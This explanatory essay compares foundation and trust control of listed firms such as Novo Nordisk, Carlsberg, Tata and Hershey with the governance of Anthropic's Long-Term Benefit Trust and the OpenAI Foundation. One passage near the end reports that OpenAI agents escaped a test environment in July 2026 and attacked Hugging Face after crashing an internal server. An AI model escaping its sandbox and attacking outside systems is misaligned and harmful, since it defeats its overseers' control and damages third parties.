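# Trust and foundation control of listed companies as a model for AI labs

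## What does it mean for a trust or foundation to control a listed company?

A trust or foundation controls a listed company when it can choose the company's board, even though other investors own most of the shares. The arrangement is old, and it is fairly common in northern Europe. One foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, and another controls the brewer Carlsberg. In India, charitable trusts own most of Tata Sons, the Tata group's parent company. In Pennsylvania, a trust that funds a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey.

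Two developers of advanced AI have similar controlling bodies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the OpenAI Foundation. Building advanced AI takes more money than donors give, and the investors who supply it want a return. A body with a stated purpose and power over the board is supposed to keep the company to its mission when that conflicts with investors' returns. The older companies provide the closest evidence of how well this works.

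Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company announced the next day that it had closed its offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is still private. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reported that OpenAI was not planning to list before 2027.

### How votes come apart from ownership

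An ordinary share carries both voting rights and cash-flow rights, which are claims on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. If every share has one vote, a shareholder needs more than half the capital to be sure of control, but company lawyers have several ways to reduce that share.

The commonest is to issue two classes of share with unequal votes. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, describes how Danish foundations kept A shares with high voting rights while outside investors bought B shares with low ones. Suppose a fraction *a* of the capital carries ten votes a share and the rest carries one. The ten-vote shares then have 10*a* votes for every 1 − *a* votes on the other side, so their holder's share of the total is:

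10*a* / (10*a* + 1 − *a*)

The holder has a majority of the votes when 10*a* exceeds 1 − *a*, which means holding more than 1/11, or 9.1%, of the capital. Five per cent of the capital gives about 34% of the votes, 10% gives 53%, and 25% gives 77%. A two-thirds majority, which many companies require for changes to their articles, takes one-sixth of the capital. If each of the holder's shares carries *k* votes instead of ten, the threshold for a simple majority is 1/(*k* + 1) of the capital.

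The formula assumes that one holder owns all the ten-vote shares and no others, but real holdings are more mixed. Thomsen gives the example of Investor AB, the Swedish investment company of the Wallenberg family's foundations, in which the foundations had 23% of the capital and a little over 50% of the votes. Investor AB's A shares carry ten times the votes of its B shares, so the foundations would have had 75% of the votes if their stake had consisted of all the A shares and no B shares. Other people evidently own A shares too.

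Anthropic's founders instead use a single Class F share, held by Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this share 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's voting weight adjusts whenever the company issues new Class A shares, so it stays at 50.1%, whereas ten-vote shares can be diluted when a company raises new capital. All Class A shares together have the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so an investor who bought a tenth of them would have just under 5% of the general vote. The co-founders' economic stake is only about 10% of the company, by the count in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

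A special share can also let its holder choose directors without a general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no dividend, no claim on sale proceeds and no vote on other shareholder matters. Founder LLC, Anthropic's other controller, has the decisive vote on the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals. At OpenAI, the Foundation controls the board through the Class N share. Microsoft owns 27% of the company and the Foundation 26%, but only the Foundation appoints directors (Pritchard 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*).

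Control can also run through a holding company, which exists mainly to own shares in other companies. A trust with 51% of a holding company that in turn owns 51% of an operating company can choose both boards, but its economic interest in the operating company is 26% (0.51 × 0.51). A third layer reduces that to 13%. In practice, the stakes further down the chain are often below half. Thomsen notes that the big Swedish groups usually control their companies through dominant minority positions, and that Investor AB had 76 people at headquarters while the companies below it had more than 600,000 employees. The Tata trusts also work through a holding company. Each layer reduces the capital needed for control but adds another board between the trust and the business.

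A veto is the narrowest form of control. A golden share lets its holder, usually a government, block specified decisions, such as a sale of the company, regardless of the share's value. It does not let the holder appoint a chief executive or set strategy. Dutch protective foundations have more power than a veto holder but less than full control. They hold an option on preference shares, which they can exercise to outvote a bidder temporarily.

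### Who appoints the controllers, and who can enforce the purpose

The words "trust" and "foundation" cover several legal forms, and a body's name doesn't reliably show which one it has. Control depends on how the people in charge get their seats and who can go to court or to a regulator if they neglect the body's purpose.

A *foundation* in the Danish sense has no owners or members. A founder, typically an entrepreneur, irrevocably gives it shares and writes its charter. Its board usually elects its own successors, though at some foundations the founding family or an outside institution names members. According to Thomsen, a government agency called the Foundation Authority checks that boards obey the law and their charters. It must approve changes to a charter and can replace a board, though it rarely does. It has no general power over business decisions. A foundation with a controlling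 stake in a business is called an enterprise foundation, or industrial foundation.

A *charitable trust* is a common-law arrangement in which trustees hold property for a charitable purpose. The trust deed determines who appoints new trustees, often the existing trustees. Because the beneficiary is the public, or some broad part of it, private individuals can rarely sue to enforce the trust. In the United States, the state attorney general enforces it on the public's behalf.

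A *purpose trust* also serves a purpose rather than named people, but the purpose need not be charitable. Courts long distrusted such trusts because nobody had standing to enforce them. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, points out that Delaware passed a statute in 2008 allowing them to exist in perpetuity. To make a purpose trust enforceable, the trust document usually names an enforcer or a court appoints one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so much depends on what its own documents provide.

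A *nonprofit corporation* is a company without shareholders. It may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who run it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. Some nonprofit corporations have members who elect the directors, but in many others the directors choose their successors. Attorneys general enforce the corporation's purpose if it is charitable. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation despite its name, and answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

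In all four forms, the people in charge often pick their own successors, and shareholders cannot vote them out. The forms differ mainly in outside enforcement, which is firmest for Danish foundations and charities and least certain for a purpose trust without a charitable aim.

A company has legal duties of its own even when a trust or foundation controls it. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form lets directors put the mission ahead of profit in a given case. It does not determine who the directors are, a gap that a special share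 like Class T fills. Delaware also lets only stockholders sue over the balancing, so people outside the company cannot enforce it.

Nasdaq has its own category, the "controlled company", for companies in which one person, group or company has more than half the voting power for the election of directors. It exempts them from some of its usual rules on independent directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes Anthropic's controlled-company status to the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption from having an independent nominating and corporate governance committee to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. It is a little odd that an independent trust's control has allowed a senior manager into a role that Nasdaq would otherwise reserve for independent directors.

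### Control for income and control for a mission

A charity could take less risk by owning a spread of investments instead of running a business. Eldar and Ørberg argue that charities run businesses for two quite different reasons, and that writers who describe all such companies as "purpose-driven" fail to distinguish between the two.

In the income-generating model, a nonprofit controls a business because the business produces money for charity. Eldar and Ørberg put Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea in this group, and their shorter essay, *Is It Really About Purpose?*, adds Carlsberg. On their account, these firms sell drugs, watches, furniture and beer much as their competitors do and try to maximise the value of their cash flows. The nonprofit then spends its dividends on charity. Control is useful because strong brands and patents yield steady income, whereas a market portfolio can slump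 just when donations fall. The main danger is that the profits never reach the charity, for instance because its board becomes absorbed in the business and leaves the money there. Eldar and Ørberg think this risk is relatively small, since the nonprofit and any outside investors both want cash over the long run.

In the socially oriented model, the business itself is meant to do good. A nonprofit might control a fair-trade importer, a firm that employs people shut out of the labour market, or a developer of a risky technology. The nonprofit does not need large dividends and prefers to put profits back into the mission. Its control works as a commitment device by keeping later investors from rewriting the charter and putting someone in place to watch the managers. The danger is that pressure for profit overwhelms the company's mission. Eldar and Ørberg use OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring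 as their example. A nonprofit formally controlled OpenAI, but the company depended on Microsoft for capital and as a commercial partner. They argue that such leverage can leave a nonprofit with formal control but little real power.

The models can overlap. At Patagonia, the American clothing company, a nonprofit receives the profits and spends them on environmental causes, while a perpetual purpose trust holds the votes and keeps production in line with environmental aims. Anthropic separates votes from cash-flow rights in a similar way, but its cash-flow rights belong to investors. The two models also leave out a motive that Thomsen stresses, the preservation and development of the company itself. Most industrial foundations have this business goal in their charters alongside the philanthropic one. A foundation that refuses a takeover to keep the company independent is not obviously serving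 either charity income or a social mission.

Anthropic's trust can only belong to the socially oriented model, because it has no income from the company to spend. OpenAI now looks like a hybrid. Eldar and Ørberg read its 2025 restructuring as a move toward the income model, because it removed the limits on investors' profits, gave the nonprofit a 26% stake and a warrant for more shares, and shifted the nonprofit's purpose toward spending on health, disease research and resilience to AI. But the Foundation still controls the board, and its grants so far are small relative to its holdings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million.

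The table compares the two labs with the four older companies. The OpenAI percentage dates from October 2025, before the funding rounds of 2026. The older companies' figures are rounded levels from the mid-2020s, which show the pattern but not exact current holdings.

| Company | Controlling body | Share of capital | Votes or appointment right | Purpose of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (purpose trust) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no general vote | Mission: responsible development of advanced AI |
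| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit corporation) | 26%, plus a warrant | Appoints the board | Mission: AI that benefits humanity; also income for charity |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation (enterprise foundation) | About 28% | About 77% of votes | Income for research and other charity; a stable owner for the company |
| Carlsberg | Carlsberg Foundation (enterprise foundation) | About 30% | About three-quarters of votes | Income for science and culture; a stable owner for the company |
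| Tata Sons (unlisted; holds stakes in listed Tata companies) | Tata Trusts (charitable trusts) | About 66% | About 66% of votes | Income for charity |
| Hershey | Hershey Trust Company, as trustee for a school (charitable trust) | Just over a quarter | Nearly 80% of votes | Income for the school |

All four of the older bodies mainly want money for a cause outside the business. Their record can show whether a controller without owners of its own can keep a large company solvent, fend off bidders and stay in place for a century. It is much weaker evidence of whether such a controller would make a company give up profit, because a foundation that lives on dividends seldom has reason to want that. That question matters most for an AI lab, whose board might have to hold back a profitable model because it is dangerous, despite pressure from investors and competitors.

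Eldar and Ørberg want rules that make reasonable sums flow to the charity when a company exists to generate income, and stricter oversight when it is socially oriented, above all through controllers who are independent of financial investors. Anthropic has gone further towards this independence than any other company in the table, since its trust has no economic stake and the company describes the trustees as financially disinterested. But a stake also gives a controller a reason to pay attention. The Danish foundations lose income when their companies do badly, while Anthropic's trustees will need a motive that isn't financial.

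## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do now that the company is listed?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and it must do nearly everything else through those four. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's commitment to develop AI responsibly. The answer depends on where the dispute comes to a vote. The trust, the founders and the employees each decide some matters, but public investors decide very little unless the founders disagree among themselves.

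### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A, which carries one vote a share and a claim on profits. Class N carries the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as mainly strategic business partners, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the S-1 in his newsletter thezvi, names Google and Amazon among them. When a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares. Such sales dilute the votes of the other Class A holders. (OpenAI's Class N share is unrelated.)

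The remaining three classes carry votes and no money.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters and three board seats, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | General matters and the same three board seats, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
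| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class E is the least familiar of these. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic allots it almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so those who pledge more have more say. In September, before Anthropic filed publicly, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues. One of those issues appears to be who fills a board seat that the trust would otherwise fill alone.

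### Seven founders and one share

Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported from an early copy of the filing that each continuing founder has one vote and a majority of them decides how the share is voted. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control 50.1% of the general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote in Founder LLC.

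Unlike a founder who personally holds a company's high-vote stock, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three other founders to vote with him to win. However, the seven founders have worked together since they left OpenAI in 2020, and two of them are siblings.

Some Founder LLC decisions need more than a simple majority. Libnanews reports that if the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while the Class A holders back it by 60 to 40. The Class F votes then also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes by that margin. Ordinary stockholders therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

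The founders also own Class A shares, which each can vote as they like. According to the prospectus figures that Financial Express reproduces, the seven hold 241 to 245 million shares each, or about 1.7 billion in total, including some options and unvested stock. If the founders have about a tenth of the Class A votes, in line with their economic stake, they control roughly 55% of the general vote when they vote together (50.1% plus a tenth of 49.9%).

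Those votes don't count in electing the trust's four directors, but founders who vote together can fill the other three seats.

### The trust's four seats

The trust can elect and remove the directors in most of its seats without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic writes in the S-1 that the trust "generally has the authority" to do this, and the word "generally" allows for an important exception.

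One of the four seats is a "designated" seat, according to a TechCrunch report that the Chinese outlet ifeng (2026) relayed the day after the S-1 came out. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat and put the decision to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, one of the seven people behind the Class F share, sits on that committee.

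The trust fills three of the seven seats by itself, and the founders can fill three with Class F. The designated seat therefore decides which side has the majority, and to fill it the trust needs the support of either the nominating committee or the employees.

Shortly before the listing, the trust had elected only three of the six directors in office, short of a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists who had elected each director as of early October. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred investors had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.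 The trust's fourth seat was vacant, and ifeng still reported a vacancy on the board at the end of the month.

That left three directors from each side. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. The trust had the right to appoint a majority, but by leaving a seat empty it had let Dario Amodei decide any question on which the two groups split. The casting vote may not have survived the listing, since loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the offering closed. Even without the casting vote, an empty seat would leave the trust's appointees without a majority.

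### The trustees and their record

The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* describes. Stockholders don't vote on the choice, and no outside institution appoints trustees. Anthropic therefore has a voice in selecting the people who select most of its board, though the trustees make the final decision. Because terms are short, a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the seat within a year without anyone having to show misconduct.

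Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023 and phased in its power over the board, promising it a majority of the seats within four years. The trust was slow to fill its seats. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, and its second, Hastings, a year later. Liddell and Narasimhan followed. By October 2026, Kreps had left the board and the trust again had a seat to fill.

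Trustees have turned over faster than directors. The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zachary Robinson, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano. Matheny and Christiano left within a year. Richard Fontaine, who works on national security, joined in 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bahl's and Robinson's terms ended at the same time.

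Cuéllar had also left by late October. ifeng then named four trustees: Shah, the chair and the only one left from the founding group; Fontaine; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trust therefore entered the last weeks before the listing with four of its five trustees and, if the board seat stayed vacant, one director short.

Anthropic's S-1 lists the trustees' intended expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in office in October came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Christiano, who left in 2024, was the only founding trustee whose career was in AI alignment research. Mowshowitz writes that the trust still looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may suit the trust's main task of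 picking competent and independent directors, but they would be less suited to judging for themselves whether a particular model was too dangerous to release.

In early October, loops noted that the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, was not public and that the trust had no duty to make public filings. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can obtain from Delaware, shows what the Class T share can do, but not how the trustees reach decisions among themselves or what could oblige them to give the share up.

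### What the trust cannot do

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, because that decision belongs to the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust's authority under the prospectus comes from its say over who sits on the board. The trustees can elect directors who are willing to dismiss him or remove directors who are not.

The trust also has no power to stop a model release. According to Libnanews, it does not manage the company day to day or set its strategy, and apart from making appointments it has only an advisory role. The trustees cannot tell their directors how to vote, because a Class T director, like any director of a Delaware company, has to use his or her own judgement. A director who thinks a release is justified may vote for it. If the trustees disagree, they can only replace the director, and customers may already be using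 the model by then.

At the time of the S-1, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, The Standard reported. The trust had elected both. Serving on the committee gives them an early view of the risks, and so a chance to bring a dispute to the full board before a release.

Other decisions go to the stockholders, where the trust has no general vote, so it can bring about much less than it can block through its directors. If a merger needed only a simple majority of the general vote, the founders could approve it with Class F alone. But Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger first, so the trust's directors could prevent it from reaching a stockholder vote.

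### The stockholder override

All of this assumes that the trust keeps its Class T share and the powers attached to it. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement experimental and included what it described as a failsafe, which allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The announcement did not give the percentages required, but said they would rise as the trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections by then. Critics called this override a kill switch. Enough investors acting together could abolish the trust that was meant to resist them.

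The override does not seem to have been in the company's charter just before the listing. loops found a clause in the charter that allowed Anthropic to convert the Class T share into ordinary common stock, which would have ended the trust's control of the board. But the conversion needed the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. That agreement could, for example, oblige the trustees to consent once enough stockholders had voted for a change, in which case the trustees could not use their veto under the charter to block it.

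The listing changed who could take part in overriding the trust. Venture investors had held preferred stock with its own votes, and Anthropic now also has Class F and Class E shares. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He includes this coalition in his list of main findings but doesn't give the size of the vote it needs there.

The coalition could succeed through the designated seat without a supermajority of stockholders. The founders fill three seats with Class F. If the designated director sides with them and the trust tries to remove that director, the nominating committee can send the matter to the employees. If the employees keep the director, the founders can outvote the trust four to three on the board, even though the trust keeps all its formal powers.

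This route is limited because employees only settle disputes over people the trust has chosen. According to the published description, they can reject the trust's nominee or protect a sitting director, but they cannot put forward their own candidate. If the seat is empty and employees keep rejecting nominees, the board ends up split three to three.

Changing the Class T share itself is subject to separate conditions, as Libnanews notes. The protection any supermajority rule gives the trust depends heavily on whether Class F votes count towards it. This example uses a 75% threshold, chosen only for illustration, and again assumes that the founders own a tenth of the Class A shares. If only Class A votes count, the founders start with 10% of the vote and need another 65 points from the other holders' 90, or 72% of those holders' votes. If Class F votes count as well, the founders start with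 about 55% and need 20 of the other holders' 45 points, or 44%, so the same threshold would protect the trust much less.

If employees had a separate vote, a rule requiring their consent would protect the trust against the founders whenever the staff trusted the trustees more than the founders, but it would protect very little if the staff usually sided with them.

### A release that the founders want

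Suppose Anthropic has trained a profitable model and the founders want to release it. The four directors the trust elected think it is too dangerous, while the other three agree with the founders.

If the full board votes on whether to hold the model back, the trust's directors win by four to three and can instruct management to do so. If the chief executive refuses, they can dismiss him, since dismissing executives is ordinarily a board's job. They cannot remove him from the board, because his seat is one of those elected by Class F and Class A stockholders. They also have to raise the matter before the model is released, because management can release it without a board vote unless the board has reserved that decision for itself.

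If one of the trust's four seats were vacant, as one was in October 2026, the vote would be tied at three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie, presumably in favour of release. He could get his way even without a casting vote, because a tied motion to stop the release fails and management can go ahead. The trustees can prevent this by keeping all four seats filled. They can fill three of them on their own, but they need the committee's or the employees' agreement to fill the designated one.

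The founders might instead take the dispute to the stockholders, where they would win with 50.1% of the vote even if every other Class A holder opposed them. The vote would have little legal effect, because in Delaware the board manages the company and stockholders cannot normally order it to launch a product. The general vote also cannot remove the trust's directors. But if one of the other three directors had joined the trust's four in opposing the release, the founders could use the Class F vote to replace that director at the next election.

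A change of mind by one of the trust's own four directors is more dangerous for the trust. If that director came to support the release, the founders would have a majority of four to three. The trustees could then remove the director and elect someone more cautious. For three of the seats, nobody can stop them, but if the designated director changed sides, the nominating committee could refuse the removal and ask the employees to decide.

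The staff of an AI company may well support its founders. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker recounts. At Anthropic, employees who supported the founders would have a formal vote on a seat that could decide the outcome. They might equally back the trust, particularly if the colleagues who had tested the model shared its directors' fears. Votes on Class E stock depend largely on charitable pledges, so the result could also differ from what most employees want.

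The trust is therefore in a strong position in this dispute if it has already filled its seats with directors who stand firm. Having to restore its majority during the dispute would leave it weak, because finding a new nominee takes time and employees may have to vote on a contested one.

### What changes when the founders leave

The founders' power can end if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share, without paying for it, after another 450 days, so the whole process takes about eighteen months. According to the September report that Business Standard relayed, founders are eligible only while they keep a minimum number of shares. Libnanews reports that some other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

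Until then, departures leave the power with fewer people. If Founder LLC decides by simple majority, it needs four votes when it has seven members but only two when it has three. Two people could then direct 50.1% of the general vote at one of the world's most valuable companies.

According to Mowshowitz, Class E expires together with Class F. The Class A holders then elect the three seats that the founders used to fill, and they vote on general stockholder matters in proportion to their shares. The trust keeps its four seats as long as the Class T share remains in place. Without the employee shares, the employee check on the designated seat presumably lapses, which would leave the trust without a rival inside the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. In the dispute over the dangerous model, the trust's directors would face three others chosen by public investors, and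 the founders would no longer have a block of votes to support management.

At the same time, the board divides into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. The Standard notes that companies once favoured staggered terms as a defence against hostile takeovers, but that large American companies have since mostly moved to annual elections. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members. If the three seats open to Class A holders were spread across the groups, a hostile investor would need three annual meetings to win them all, and would still have only a minority on the board. Staggered terms replace some of the protection that the founders' votes provided, but they make directors slower to answer to stockholders on subjects such as pay and strategy.

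Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission came to hold the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But the new holder could choose four directors who gave safety very little weight when balancing it against profit. If both the Class T and Class F shares ended, the Class A holders would presumably elect the whole board, as shareholders do at most listed companies.

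## What control does the OpenAI Foundation have over OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, and one of its committees can stop the company from releasing a model. Anthropic's trust has neither power. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so in most matters they supervise themselves.

### From a nonprofit to a company with shareholders

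OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. By 2019 they had concluded that donations would not pay for the research they planned. They moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary, as Fried and Reiter (2026) describe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Investors and employees could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and any profit above that cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". In November 2023 the directors used their control to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days.

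In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. The business would become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit would keep a large stake but lose control, and would spend its money on health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter trace the plan partly to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and had a say in the change, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

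OpenAI still removed the profit cap. It argued that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but made less sense with many strong competitors.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by a former OpenAI employee and advocates from two nonprofit groups, objected that the new plan weakened the directors' duties. Directors of the old subsidiary had to put the mission first, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance it against other interests, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to put it first. By the time the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the attorneys general had obtained such a requirement, but only for decisions about safety and security.

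### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC, through OpenAI's Class N share. Fried and Reiter, citing the certificate, explain that the Foundation has a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns at least one Class N share. Issuing new ordinary shares therefore doesn't reduce its control, much as it doesn't reduce the Anthropic founders' 50.1%.

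OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general, who in return agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N share. Delaware News (2025) announced that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had secured the same powers of appointment and removal for the board.

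Under this 2025 memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or sell material assets. It needs the same approval to issue more Class N shares and, with an exception for Class B stock, to create new shares that vote on directors. Investors therefore cannot dilute the Foundation's rights or remove them by amendment without its consent.

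Other stockholders do have one power over the board. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the directors, or three of the nine, in any twelve months. Commentators differ on whether the Foundation's shares count in this vote. Fried and Reiter count only the shares that the Foundation does not own. Not For Private Gain expects the Foundation's ordinary shares to make a removal harder, which implies that they count too (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

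Removal is much harder if the Foundation's own shares count in the vote. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the ordinary shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Without the Foundation's shares, a removal takes two-thirds of the remaining 74%, or about 49% of all ordinary shares. Microsoft could then block it alone, with 36% of the shares that count. If the Foundation's shares count and it votes against removal, the other holders need about 67% of all ordinary shares, or 90% of their own.

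The Foundation also chooses the replacement for anyone the investors remove, so investors cannot use removal to install their own candidate. Fried and Reiter conclude that this removal power is weak. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. A director who wants to keep the seat may take that threat seriously. A listing would probably weaken the threat, because a two-thirds vote is hard to gather from thousands of scattered shareholders.

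### Safety and security decisions

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The certificate forbids them to weigh stockholders' financial interests on these issues and protects them from liability for following this rule. On everything else, the directors balance interests as usual.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety matter. Releasing a model that could help someone break into computer networks presumably counts. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. The nonprofit has also lost a broader claim to govern AGI, which OpenAI had once reserved for it, and AGI is no longer excluded from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

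The Foundation exercises its own safety powers through its Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. The committee can require precautions up to and including halting a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

Otherwise, OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. An internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can overrule that decision, but no procedure that OpenAI has made public requires it to approve each model.

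Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed models on other occasions and that nobody had pushed back. This is more evidence than Anthropic's trust can offer of using its own power. However, it is unclear from Kolter's account which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

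The events of July 2026 are less reassuring. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server, and the attack followed within a week. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

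A power to halt releases would not have prevented this attack, because the agents were still in testing. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", which ought to include testing. The contract with the company and a September 2024 board resolution determine how far the committee's approval right extends to testing, but OpenAI has published neither.

The committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff for overseeing the company, though the Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations. CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders* reported in March that the Foundation had recruited Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to lead AI safety work, but that appointment was part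 of a plan for charitable spending.

If the committee is short of staff, the Foundation can get more from the company. The memorandum obliges the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, services and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### The stake and the warrant

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. It consists of ordinary shares, which are separate from Class N. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. It would then have a legal duty to the mission but would lose nothing itself if the share price fell.

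This separation lets the Foundation sell shares to fund its work without losing any control over OpenAI. It has committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. If it raised that sum by selling shares at the closing valuation of about $500 billion, its stake would fall from 26% to 21%, ignoring tax. A Danish foundation selling on that scale would have to make sure it kept its voting majority.

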